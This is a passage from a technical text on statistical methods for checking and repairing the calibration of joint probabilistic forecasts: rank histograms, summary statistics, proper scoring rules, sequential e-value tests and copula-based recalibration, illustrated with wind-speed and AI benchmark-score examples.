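A histogram of the ranks over many cases can be interpreted like a PIT histogram. In the earlier example with two benchmarks, the three draws were (60, 70), (65, 62) and (72, 75), and the actual scores were (68, 72). If the summary is the mean, the draws give 65, 63.5 and 73.5 and the outcome gives 70, so the outcome ranks 3 out of 4, counting from the lowest. If the outcome usually ranked high across cases, the forecasts of the mean would be too low.

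### What a flat histogram establishes

Allen and colleagues prove that an auto-calibrated joint forecast passes this check for every summary. The argument for the copula PIT also works here, with any summary ρ in place of the joint CDF. Among cases with the same forecast distribution F, the outcome Y follows F. So ρ(Y) follows F_ρ, the forecast's CDF for the summary, and F_ρ(ρ(Y)) is uniform, with the usual randomisation if F_ρ has jumps. Pooling cases with different forecasts keeps the values uniform. If the forecast is a set of M draws instead of a formula, the outcome and the draws are M + 1 independent vectors from F, so every rank is equally likely.

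The proof holds for any ρ, even one that depends on F, as long as the analyst chooses it without using the outcome. A single histogram that is too uneven to be explained by chance therefore shows that the joint forecast isn't auto-calibrated.

Passing the check for a few summaries proves much less. Each output is a summary, so a forecaster with ten calibrated marginals has passed ten of these checks and may still have the dependence wrong. Errors in different cases can also cancel. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) study the same rank check for software that computes posterior distributions, the updated beliefs of a Bayesian analysis. They show that if a summary's distribution is wrong but its ranks are uniform overall, the ranks must be uneven within some group of cases, and the remaining cases compensate.

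One remedy they describe is to reverse the sign of the summary in one group so that the errors add up. For example, the unfocused forecaster's PIT falls in the lowest tenth 17.4% of the time after heads but only 2.6% after tails. If the analyst uses y after heads and −y after tails, the PIT falls in the lowest tenth 17.4% of the time in both groups, so the error is obvious.

Modrák and colleagues also prove that for any wrong distribution, the error can be detected with some summary. Their example is the true density divided by the forecast density, but computing it requires the true density, and an analyst who knew that wouldn't need the check.

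### A catalogue of summaries

In the table, d is the number of outputs and rⱼ is the rank of output j among the M draws and the outcome. Each summary applies to the draws and the outcome in the same way.

| Summary | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | average of the rⱼ | Whether the vector is high or low overall |
| Band depth | average of (M + 1 − rⱼ)(rⱼ − 1) | How central the vector is among the others |
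| Mean | ȳ = (y₁ + … + y_d)/d | The overall level |
| Spread | s² = average of (yⱼ − ȳ)² | How much the outputs differ from one another |
| Dependence at lag h | −γ(h)/s², where γ(h) is half the average of (yⱼ − yⱼ₊ₕ)² | How similar outputs h places apart are |
| Threshold count | share of outputs with yⱼ > t | How widespread high values are |
| Density level | f(y), the forecast density at y | How close the vector is to the forecast's most likely values |
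| Principal component | vₖ · y | Position along one of the forecast's main directions of variation |

The copula PIT fits the same scheme, with the joint CDF as the summary, and so do checks that use a proper scoring rule.

The average rank and the mean usually give similar results, but the average rank doesn't depend on units. The mean, spread and dependence summaries need the outputs to be on a common scale. Otherwise, if one output is a score in percent and another is a running time in seconds, the one with the larger numbers will dominate the summary. Allen and colleagues suggest standardising with past data, and note that this changes what the histogram tests.

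Band depth counts the pairs of other vectors that enclose a vector's value on each output. On output j, rⱼ − 1 of the other vectors are lower and M + 1 − rⱼ are higher, so the number of enclosing pairs is (rⱼ − 1)(M + 1 − rⱼ). In the two-benchmark example, the outcome has a band depth of 2 and the draws have 1, 1 and 0, so the outcome is the most central of the four vectors. Outcomes that are outlying too often produce too many low ranks, but either overconfidence or bias can cause this.

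The dependence summary uses the variogram, γ(h), which measures how quickly values change with distance. It requires the outputs to have a meaningful order, as hours or locations do, but benchmark outputs have no such order. With two outputs the summary is useless, because −γ(1)/s² equals −2 for every vector and all the ranks are random. A weighted sum of squared differences over all pairs would avoid choosing an order, but with equal weights it is proportional to the spread.

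The PIT of the density level is the probability that a vector drawn from the forecast has a density no higher than the outcome's. A value below 0.1 means the outcome lies outside the smallest region containing 90% of the forecast probability. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) calls this region a highest predictive density set. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2025) writes the same PIT as one minus the forecast probability inside the set whose boundary passes through the outcome.

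For a joint normal forecast, this check is equivalent to checking Dovern and Manner's squared distance from the forecast mean. The benchmark example in the last section had a distance-based PIT of 0.68, so its density-level PIT is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* also reports the average squared distance, which should equal the number of outputs.

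### Which errors each summary reveals

Allen and colleagues simulated ten jointly normal outputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between outputs i and j was exp(−|i − j|/τ), where τ was 1, so neighbouring outputs had a correlation of 0.37. For each of 10,000 cases, they drew 20 samples from a forecast with one error. Either its mean was too high or too low by 0.5 on every output, its variance was 0.85 or 1.25, or its τ was 0.5 or 2.

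| Summary | Wrong mean | Wrong variance | Wrong correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Yes | No | Yes |
| Band depth | Yes, but not its direction | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | Yes | Slightly | Slightly |
| Spread | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence at lag 1 | No | No | Yes |

The entries on correlation for the average rank and band depth come from a similar ten-output simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen. Both histograms were U-shaped when the forecast correlations faded too quickly with distance. The average rank did reveal a wrong spread when the error was larger, with forecast standard deviations, rather than variances, of 0.85 and 1.25.

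The true standard deviation of the mean of the ten outputs is 0.44, so a bias of 0.5 is more than one standard deviation for the mean but only half of one for a single output. If the forecast is too high by this amount, about 44% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast for the mean, compared with 22% for a single output. The standard deviation of the mean also depends on the correlation between outputs, and a forecast with τ = 0.5 gives a value of only 0.36.

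The spread summary is similarly ambiguous because strongly correlated outputs stay close together. A forecast that overestimates the correlation therefore looks as if it underestimates the variance. Dividing by s² makes the dependence summary much less sensitive to the variance.

The simulation shifted every output in the same direction, which makes the error easier to detect from the mean. If the forecast were 0.5 too high on five outputs and 0.5 too low on the other five, the offsets would cancel in the mean and its histogram would be flat. The spread histogram would be uneven, because these offsets raise the expected forecast spread from 0.80 to 1.05. An analyst could easily mistake this unevenness for a variance error.

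### Wind speeds over Europe

Allen and colleagues applied the same approach to forecasts of wind speed five days ahead at 1,056 grid points in central Europe. The test covered 1,045 forecasts, each consisting of 11 draws from a weather model. For observations, they used reanalysis data, which reconstruct past weather by combining measurements with a model.

The study compared the raw draws with two corrected versions. Both versions used the same statistical correction at each grid point, so they had identical marginals. This correction discards the dependence between points, so each version restored it by reordering the corrected values. Ensemble copula coupling puts the values at each point in the same rank order as the raw draws, while the Schaake shuffle uses the rank order of past observations.

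At individual grid points, the raw forecasts were slightly overconfident, and the correction fixed this. The band-depth histogram was uneven for the raw forecasts and much flatter for the version with ensemble copula coupling. Someone who checked only the marginals and band depth might have concluded that the joint forecast was now sound.

The dependence histogram, however, showed that the raw forecasts severely underestimated how similar neighbouring points would be, and that ensemble copula coupling preserved this error. The Schaake shuffle reduced it, but formal tests still rejected calibration on this summary for all three versions.

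The raw forecasts were already adequate for some uses. They were fairly reliable for the average wind speed over the region, the variation in wind speed across it, and the share of points with wind speeds above 6 metres per second. Allen and colleagues expect that measurements from weather stations would have revealed larger errors than the reanalysis did.

### Principal components

The first principal component of a distribution is the direction in which it varies most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Laajil and colleagues propose projections onto these directions as summaries. For each case, they estimate the forecast's covariance matrix from draws, find its kth principal component vₖ, and project the outcome and the draws onto it.

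They tested this on the same ten-output distribution, again with 10,000 cases and 20 draws. Each forecast had one of five errors: a mean 0.5 too high, a variance 1.75 times too large, correlations that faded too quickly (τ = 0.3), or one of two distortions of the covariance matrix. The principal-component summary was the only one whose histograms were uneven for all five errors.

That result is limited because two older summaries, the mean and the spread, would together have found every error. The paper reports that the mean responded to the first three and the spread to both covariance distortions. One of these distortions also makes at least one marginal wrong, although it is supposed to leave the marginals unchanged. The appendix defines it as multiplying the variance along the leading directions by a constant and dividing it by the same constant along an equal number of minor ones, which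 always increases the total variance.

A more serious problem is that the forecast itself determines the directions. Suppose two outputs have standard deviations of 5 and 4 and a correlation of 0.6, and the forecaster states both marginals correctly but treats the outputs as independent. The forecast's covariance matrix is then diagonal, so its principal components are the two outputs themselves. Both histograms are flat, and the check fails to detect the false assumption of independence. Checking the sum of the two outputs would reveal the error, because about 19% of totals fall outside the forecast's 90% interval.

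*Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb, 2025), an earlier version of this work, describes the method as acting like a marginal check "in a rotated space". In this example, the forecast doesn't rotate the space. If the two standard deviations were equal, every direction would be a principal component, and sampling noise in the draws would determine which one was used.

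The sign of a component is also arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same direction. Reversing a summary turns its PIT value Z into 1 − Z, so reversing it in only some cases can change the set of PIT values, contrary to a proposition by Laajil and colleagues. Modrák and colleagues prove that two summaries give equivalent checks if one is an increasing function of the other in every case, or a decreasing function in every case. They also give an example where reversing only some cases changes the result.

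A correct forecast passes whatever the signs, so the check remains valid, but the check may no longer reveal a bias. With random signs, a forecast that is half a standard deviation too high along a component has 13% of outcomes in each of its lowest and highest tenths, which looks like mild overconfidence. In the simulation by Laajil and colleagues, the mean error along the first component is about 1.1 standard deviations, which leaves a clear U shape even with random signs. Requiring the weights in v to have a positive sum makes the sign consistent when most of the weights have the same sign, as they usually do for the first component of positively correlated outputs.

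The analyst should also estimate the components from a separate set of draws, which the published algorithm doesn't require. With ten independent outputs of variance 1, a set of 20 draws typically has a variance of about 2.5 along its own first component, because that is the direction in which those draws happen to vary most. The outcome still has variance 1, so even a perfect forecast would produce a hump in the histogram. Along the last components the draws vary too little, which produces a U shape, and pooling all the components can hide both distortions.

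Laajil and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends only on "second-order structure", meaning variances and covariances. This is true of how it chooses directions, but the PIT check along each direction compares whole distributions, so it can find errors that the covariance matrix doesn't show. Suppose a forecaster states the normal copula from the two-risk example, with correlation 0.5, when the true distribution is the example's mixture, which has the same correlation but makes the two scores identical half the time. The first component has almost exactly the right coverage, with 9.9% of outcomes outside the 90% interval. The second component is the difference between the scores, so half of its PIT values are exactly 0.5. An analyst who kept only the first component, which accounts for 75% of the variance, would miss the error.

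But such errors can go completely undetected if the directions are uninformative. Suppose two normally distributed outputs have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and after standardising they always have the same magnitude, with signs that agree half the time. They are uncorrelated, so a forecast of independent normal outputs has the right covariance matrix and marginals. Both components pass, even though the forecast treats the outputs as independent when they are always extreme together.

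Laajil and colleagues also measured calibration on 18 real data sets with 2 to 16 outputs, using the average gap between the observed distribution of PIT values and the uniform one. For a standard neural network, the density level had the largest gap of the seven summaries they compared on 11 data sets, and the principal-component summary did not have the largest on any.

### Taking the summary from the decision

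If the loss from every available action depends on the outcome only through T = ρ(Y), then T is the natural summary. The expected losses depend only on the forecast of T, so errors in the rest of the joint forecast can't affect the choice. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, gives the example of an electricity supplier with calibrated forecasts of generation and of demand. If the forecasts misstate the dependence between the two, they can greatly underestimate the chance of a shortage, so the useful summary is generation minus demand.

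The ten outputs from the second section, each with variance 1 and every pair with correlation 0.5, show how much such checks can reveal. The forecaster has all the marginals right but assumes independence:

| Event | Forecast probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total falls outside its central 90% interval | 10% | 48% |
| Largest output falls below its forecast 5% point | 5% | 30% |
| At least three outputs land in their top tenths | 7% | 14% |

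Each row matters to a different user. Someone setting a budget needs the total, someone setting a safety margin needs the largest value, and someone writing an emergency plan needs the number of thresholds crossed at once. All three would find the error without estimating a copula or a conditional distribution.

The same approach can be used for the question about five benchmark intervals. The summary is the number of intervals that miss the actual score, and the past cases are earlier models with forecasts and scores on all five benchmarks. If misses are independent, only 0.9% of models should have three or more. A larger percentage would be evidence that misses tend to occur together.

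As with any single output, the forecast of T can have uniform PIT values without being auto-calibrated, so it could mislead someone using it to make a decision in a particular case.

### Blind spots and combinations

Checking a chosen summary leaves everything else unchecked. Suppose two outputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, but a forecaster treats them as independent and gives each a variance of 1.5. The true and forecast variances of the sum are both 3, so the sum passes the check. The difference has a true variance of 1 but a forecast variance of 3, so the forecast's 90% interval for the difference contains 99.6% of outcomes. Validating this forecast for decisions about the total therefore gives no reason to trust it for comparisons between the outputs.

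The same pattern appears in real models. Desobry and colleagues trained a network with 16 outputs to pass the dependence check. They measured calibration error by the same average gap. The network's error on that summary fell from 0.084 to 0.020, but its error on the mean rose from 0.058 to 0.071.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore recommend using several summaries. Lakatos uses four and warns that a nearly flat histogram for one doesn't imply overall calibration. The summaries should complement each other. In the wind-speed data, the outcome's rank under the mean had a correlation of 0.95 with its rank under the average rank, so adding the average rank to the mean helped little. The outcome's rank under band depth had correlations between −0.09 and 0.08 with its ranks under all the other summaries.

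Specialised summaries can reveal errors that general ones miss. In another simulation, Allen and colleagues used 900 outputs on a grid and made forecasts whose correlations faded with distance at the wrong relative rates in different directions. None of the general summaries they tried revealed this error. One that compared variograms in different directions revealed it clearly, but they had to suspect the error before they could design that summary.

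Modrák and colleagues are fairly optimistic about small collections of summaries. In one test, software produced the right marginals for two parameters but left out their correlation of 0.8. The ranks of the individual parameters did not reveal the error, but those of the sum, difference and product all did so relatively quickly. A summary based on the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters, revealed it first. They found it hard to think of plausible software bugs that would pass a few well-chosen checks.

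Passing these checks is less reassuring in forecasting, because a forecaster can misjudge the world in ways that no programming mistake would produce. Adding summaries also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst ran seven independent checks at the 5% level, a perfect forecast would fail at least one about 30% of the time.

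## Formal tests of joint calibration and the data they need

Knüppel and colleagues propose using a proper scoring rule as a single summary instead of combining several summaries. Under a strictly proper rule, any forecast that differs from the true distribution has a worse expected score, so in principle the score is sensitive to every feature of the joint forecast.

If the forecast has a density, they use the log score. If it consists only of draws, they use the energy score:

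ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X*‖

Here X and X* are independent draws from the forecast F, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. In the earlier example with draws (60, 70), (65, 62) and (72, 75) and actual scores (68, 72), the draws are on average 7.9 points from the outcome and 12.4 points from one another. The energy score is 7.9 − 12.4/2 = 1.7, and lower is better.

Knüppel and colleagues then offer two tests. The score-PIT test simulates many outcomes from the forecast, scores each one, and finds the share of simulated scores that are no larger than the actual score. If the forecast is auto-calibrated, these shares are uniform. The entropy test takes the difference between the actual score and the one the forecaster expected:

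D = S(F, Y) − E[S(F, X)], where X follows F

If the forecast is auto-calibrated, D averages zero, which a t-test can check. (The expected score is a generalised form of entropy.)

With the log score, the score-PIT histogram is the mirror image of the density-level histogram from the last section. With the energy score, the analyst needs separate sets of draws for the forecast and the simulated outcomes. Allen and colleagues used the same 20 draws for both, and their histograms sloped upwards for almost every type of error. Each draw was at distance zero from itself, which made the simulated scores too low.

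### Reading the entropy test as overconfidence

A positive average D means the forecasts did worse than the forecaster expected, which is a natural definition of overconfidence. Knüppel and colleagues illustrate this with two normal outputs that have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The forecast has the right means and correlation but half the true variance. In 1,000 simulated cases, the average D was clearly positive and the score-PIT histogram had a large peak above 0.9.

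In this example, the forecaster expects an average log score of 2.00 but gets 3.00, and 32% of the score-PIT values are above 0.9. If the forecast variance were too large, D would be negative on average and the histogram would slope down.

This interpretation is less reliable when the correlation is wrong. For two normal outputs with correct marginals, true correlation ρ and forecast correlation r, the average D with the log score is

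r(r − ρ)/(1 − r²)

A forecaster who gives a correlation of 0.3 when the true value is 0.5 has a negative average D and appears underconfident, although their intervals for the total of the two outputs are too narrow. If the forecaster assumes independence, r is zero and so is the average D, whatever the true correlation. The average D is also zero in non-normal cases, because the log score of an independent forecast is the sum of the marginal log scores, each of which matches its expected value on average if the marginals are correct. The log-score entropy test therefore can't detect a false assumption of independence when the marginals are correct.

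The other versions do only slightly better with two outputs. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the forecaster assumes independence, 11.3% of cases fall in the lowest tenth of the log-score PIT and 10.6% in the highest, so a test would need thousands of cases to detect the error. With the energy score, the realised average distance differs from the expected one by about 0.4%.

### Size and power

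In simulations with 50 or 200 cases and up to 50 outputs, the tests rejected correct forecasts 4% to 7% of the time at the 5% level. The table shows how often they rejected forecasts with four outputs and 200 cases. Every forecast is normal with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, and each column heading gives the true distribution. The last row is the order-invariant test by Dovern and Manner that conditions each output on all the others.

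| Test | Standard deviation 1.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, score-PIT | 86% | 39% | 94% |
| Log score, entropy | 95% | 57% | 6% |
| Energy score, score-PIT | 69% | 17% | 80% |
| Energy score, entropy | 85% | 5% | 12% |
| Dovern and Manner | 79% | 63% | 88% |

The log-score entropy test fails to detect heavier tails because the expected log score of a normal forecast depends only on the true means, variances and correlations, and the forecast had these right. The energy-score entropy test detected the wrong correlation only 11% of the time, even with 50 outputs.

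The other tests had more power when there were more outputs. With ten outputs, both log-score tests detected the wrong correlation at least 97% of the time, and the energy-score PIT test detected it 58% of the time. With two outputs, no test did so more than 17% of the time. A direct test of the correlation would have about 42% power with the same 200 cases, so an analyst who suspects a particular error should test for it directly.

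### Two case studies

Knüppel and colleagues applied the tests to forecasts of US economic growth, inflation and interest rates from late 1965. One model let volatility change over time, and no test rejected it at the 5% level on data up to the end of 2019. The other kept volatility nearly constant. For its current-quarter forecasts, the log-score entropy test gave a p-value of 89%, while the score-PIT test gave one below 0.01%.

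The two results are compatible because the constant model was overconfident before the mid-1980s and mostly underconfident during the calmer decades that followed. Its errors cancelled in the average but not in the histogram. Plotting D over time showed this change.

The second study covered daily returns on ten stock indices over 2,496 trading days. The forecast consisted of draws, so only the energy score was practical. The entropy test gave a p-value of 17% and the score-PIT test 59%. When Knüppel and colleagues kept the marginals but paired the draws at random, as if the indices were independent, both p-values fell below 0.1%. The energy score could therefore detect a complete lack of dependence with ten strongly related outputs and this many cases. The original forecast's passing results are weaker evidence that its correlations were accurate, given how the energy score performed in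 the simulations.

### Calibration tests and rankings

Analysts also use scores to rank forecasters, by comparing their average scores on the same cases. A calibration test instead compares one forecaster's average score with the average expected under that forecaster's own predictions.

The climatological and unfocused forecasters from the first section pass the two calibration tests, although their log scores are worse than the ideal forecaster's. The climatological forecaster passes because it is auto-calibrated. The unfocused forecaster is not auto-calibrated, but it passes because its forecast is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one of them correct, and is symmetric about the midpoint between them. Outcomes drawn from either distribution therefore have the same distribution of scores as outcomes drawn from the whole mixture.

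A forecaster can also fail the calibration test and still be more useful than one who passes. Someone who knows each round's mean but states a standard deviation of 3/4 when the true value is 1 expects an average log score of 1.13 (lower is better) and gets 1.52. This forecaster is clearly overconfident but still scores better than the climatological forecaster, who averaged 1.75.

### How the energy score reacts to wrong correlations

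Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, questioned whether the energy score can rank forecasts that differ in the dependence between outputs. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated their experiment with two normal outputs. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the average energy score was only about 5% worse than that of a perfect forecast.

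Ziel and Berk reply that the percentage is misleading because the difference matters relative to its sampling noise. They used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. With 512 cases and a true correlation of 0, this ratio reached about 4 for forecast correlations of 0.4 or more. A score designed for normal distributions did no better in that range.

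They also simulated three outputs with a peak in exactly one of them, like a household that always takes one shower, at six, seven or eight o'clock. A forecast with the same marginals but independent hours gives a 30% chance of no shower and a 4% chance of three. The energy score reliably distinguished this forecast from the true distribution with only 32 cases.

Those were large errors. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) studied subtler ones. They chose each error so that the log score would detect it with 80% power from 30 cases. When the forecast left out a correlation shared by all the outputs, the energy score's power averaged at most 25% across problem sizes. They estimate that the energy score would need hundreds or thousands of cases to match the log score.

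### What the variogram score adds

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed a score aimed at dependence in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). For each pair of outputs, the variogram score compares the observed difference with the forecast average difference:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over all pairs, the weights wᵢⱼ are chosen in advance, and p is often 0.5. A forecast with the wrong correlation gives the wrong typical difference. In the experiment with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this score worsened by about 25%.

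The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding the same constant to every output leaves all the differences between outputs unchanged, so the score can't detect a shared bias. It also can't distinguish two normal outputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.5 from two independent normal outputs with the same means but variance 0.5, since the difference has variance 1 in both cases.

A larger p doesn't necessarily improve the variogram score. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports an index of how strongly each score separates the true model from wrong ones. The index averaged 1.23 for the energy score, 2.79 for the variogram score with p = 0.5, and 78.13 for the variogram score with p = 2. But with p = 2, the variogram score sometimes ranked several wrong models above the true one.

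Marcotte and colleagues show why it helps to report both scores. They fitted a model to the output of solar power plants, treated the model as the truth, and introduced three errors into its forecasts. The table gives the resulting loss of profit for a plant operator and the power of each score with 30 cases. The CRPS is the energy score applied to each output separately and then averaged.

| Error | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
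|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Every output multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| A constant added to every output | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The two joint scores mostly missed the most damaging error. Disagreement between scores can also be a sign of error. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) fits a traffic model separately with each joint score and treats a gap between the two sets of estimates as a sign that the model's correlation structure is wrong.

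### Monitoring a system over time

The tests so far assume that the analyst fixed the number of cases in advance. Someone who monitors a system will want to check the results as they arrive, but repeating ordinary tests this way produces more false alarms. If an analyst runs a 5% test after each tenth of the data and stops at the first rejection, a perfect forecast will be rejected about 19% of the time. Testing only at the end may miss a bias that changes direction halfway through, because the errors can cancel out.

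*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. We can think of it as the payout from a one-unit bet against the forecaster.

Suppose that each forecast consists of M draws, so the outcome's rank R, for some chosen summary, lies between 1 and M + 1. Before each outcome, the analyst divides the stake over the possible ranks in proportions p(1), …, p(M + 1). The payout is

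E = (M + 1) · p(R)

If the forecast is calibrated, every rank has probability 1/(M + 1), so the expected payout is 1. The analyst puts the whole payout into the next bet, so after t cases the capital is E₁ × E₂ × … × E_t. By Ville's inequality, if the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that this capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The analyst can therefore check after every case and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20.

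For example, suppose an analyst has three draws per forecast and suspects overconfidence. The analyst stakes 35% of the capital on each of the two extreme ranks and 15% on each of the two middle ranks. An extreme rank multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a middle rank multiplies it by 0.6. If extreme ranks occur 70% of the time, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 36 cases. If the forecast is calibrated, the capital typically halves every eight cases.

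In practice, the analyst estimates the proportions from earlier ranks, so the bets adapt to whatever error appears. Every possible rank must receive a positive stake, because if a rank with no stake occurred, the capital would fall to zero and stay there. A simple rule from Arnold and colleagues ensures this by adding one imaginary case to the count for each rank. A plot of the capital over time also shows when problems arose, although a fall can mean either that the forecasts are now calibrated or that the type of error has changed.

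The test needs an adjustment for forecasts several steps ahead because the analyst places new bets before the earlier ones are settled. For forecasts k days ahead, the analyst runs k separate sequences, each using every kth day, and averages their capital. The threshold then rises by a factor of e · ln k, where e ≈ 2.718.

### Several summaries at once

With ordinary p-values, the simplest protection against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. In the stock-market study, Knüppel and colleagues also ran both tests on each index separately. One of these 20 p-values, for Hong Kong, was 0.8%. This is above the corrected threshold of 0.25%, so the result alone is weak evidence of a problem.

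For e-values, the equivalent correction multiplies the threshold by the number of summaries. Allen and colleagues' formal tests of their wind-speed forecasts covered three summaries and a lead time of five days, so the threshold was (3 × e × ln 5)/0.05, or about 262, instead of 20.

An analyst who only wants to know whether the joint forecast is calibrated can average the e-values instead. The average is also an e-value, even if the individual e-values are dependent, so the original threshold applies. A test based on the average rejects whenever the Bonferroni correction does, and sometimes earlier, but it doesn't identify which summary shows the miscalibration. Multiplying the e-values would not be valid here, because summaries of the same cases are usually dependent.

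### How many cases are enough

The simplest joint test checks whether two outputs have the correlation the forecaster stated. The analyst converts each PIT value to a normal score and computes the correlation r between the two outputs' scores across n independent cases. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), is approximately normal with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

With 27 cases and an observed correlation of 0.5, Fisher's z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.204. The 95% interval for z is 0.149 to 0.949, which corresponds to correlations from 0.15 to 0.74. Assuming independence would be a modest error if the true correlation were 0.15, but a severe one if it were 0.74.

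The number of cases needed to tell two correlations apart with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test is ((1.96 + 0.84)/(z₁ − z₂))² + 3:

| True correlation | Forecast correlation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 780 |

A few dozen cases are therefore enough to reject independence when the dependence is strong, but not to determine how strong it is. The last row matters because even a correlation of 0.1 lowered the coverage of a nominal 90% interval for the average of ten outputs to 77%. If many pairs of outputs share the same correlation, pooling them reduces the number of cases needed.

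Many published evaluations use far fewer cases. Marcotte and colleagues list six data sets common in machine-learning work on time series, on which researchers typically evaluate models with 5 to 57 test cases. One of these data sets has 5,790 time points, of which researchers typically use seven.

These figures assume independent cases. Suppose the 27 cases are AI models from nine developers, three from each, and that two models from the same developer have errors with a correlation of 0.7 on any one benchmark. An estimate of the correlation between two benchmarks relies on the products of a model's errors on them. If the errors are jointly normal and siblings resemble each other in the same way on both benchmarks, siblings' products have a correlation of 0.7², or 0.49. The effective number of cases is then

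27/(1 + 2 × 0.49) = 13.6

and the interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 widens to between −0.05 and 0.82, which includes independence.

An error shared by all the cases is even worse. If the errors of every pair of cases have a correlation of 0.1, then no number of cases can estimate the average error more precisely than ten independent cases would.

Knüppel and colleagues use standard errors that allow for dependence over time. In their simulations of forecasts four periods ahead, this kept false rejections between 5% and 8%. But the correction can't recover the information lost to dependence. With 50 cases and a forecast error variance overstated by 20%, the log-score entropy test had 82% power for forecasts one period ahead and 68% for forecasts four periods ahead.

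Testing the calibration of joint extremes takes the most data because they seldom occur. Suppose again that two risks each have a 10% chance of crossing a threshold. A forecaster who assumes independence expects both to cross in 1% of cases, but under a normal copula with correlation 0.5, both cross in 3.2%. A sample of 27 cases would contain no joint crossing 76% of the time if the risks are independent and 42% of the time if they follow the copula. A one-sided 5% test that counts joint crossings needs about 250 cases to detect the error with 80% power, or about 2,300 if each risk has only a 1% chance of crossing.

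The analyst could instead estimate the correlation from all the cases and use it to calculate the chance of a joint crossing. This needs far fewer cases, but it assumes that the copula has the same form in the tails as in the middle. For two 1% risks with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a joint crossing was 0.13% under the normal copula and 0.5% under the shared draw. Telling these two rates apart by counting crossings takes about 1,300 independent cases, and even that many would produce only about two joint crossings under the normal copula and about seven under the shared draw.

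## Repairing a joint forecast

Once a test shows that a joint forecast is wrong, an analyst can recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its forecasts after training, or change the training itself. For a single output, the best-known method comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018). The analyst collects PIT values for past cases that the model did not train on, estimates their CDF, G, and replaces the forecast F(y) with G(F(y)). For example, if 17% of past outcomes had a PIT below 0.1, the repaired forecast gives a probability of 17% to the region that used to have 10%. The new PIT values are uniform because

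P(G(F(Y)) ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ G⁻¹(u)) = G(G⁻¹(u)) = u

The analyst can do this for each of several outputs in turn, but any error in the dependence between them will remain.

### Why separate recalibration doesn't change the copula

Recalibrating output j moves each forecast value x to a new value tⱼ(x), where tⱼ is strictly increasing. Let (X₁, X₂) be a draw from the original joint forecast, which has continuous marginals F₁ and F₂ and copula C. Then

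P(t₁(X₁) ≤ t₁(x₁), t₂(X₂) ≤ t₂(x₂)) = P(X₁ ≤ x₁, X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

The new marginal CDF at tⱼ(xⱼ) is still Fⱼ(xⱼ), for the same reason. So C also satisfies Sklar's formula for the recalibrated forecast, and it is the only copula that does. The proof works for any number of outputs, even if the maps differ from case to case.

Suppose two outputs are standard normal with correlation 0.6. A forecaster gives each a standard deviation of 3/4 and treats them as independent. Recalibration multiplies every forecast value by 4/3, which makes both marginals correct, but the forecast still treats the outputs as independent. The table shows how often the forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome.

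| Forecast | Each output | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 67% | 95% |
| Each output recalibrated | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| Correlation corrected too | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Recalibration improves the interval for the total but worsens the interval for the difference. The original marginals were too narrow, which had partly offset the effect of the missing correlation on the difference.

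Some methods change the weights of a model's draws instead of their values. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026), which deals with a single output, gives the draw with rank j out of m the weight G(j/m) − G((j − 1)/m). With four draws and an overconfident model, the weights might be 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%. This doesn't extend easily to several outputs, because the draw that is lowest for one output may be second-lowest for another, and the same vector would then need two different weights. Reweighting each output separately produces several lists of values with no rule for combining them into vectors.

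### Borrowing a dependence pattern

The Schaake shuffle and ensemble copula coupling, the two weather-forecasting methods from the wind-speed study, supply such a rule:

1. Take n equally likely values from each recalibrated marginal and sort them.
2. Choose n vectors as a template, and rank the template's values on each output.
3. For each template vector, build a forecast vector from the sorted values with the same ranks.

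The Schaake shuffle uses past outcomes as the template. Suppose the recalibrated forecast for a new model consists of the coding scores 58, 62, 66 and 72 and the mathematics scores 40, 46, 51 and 59. Four earlier models provide the template:

| Earlier model | Actual scores | Ranks | New forecast vector |
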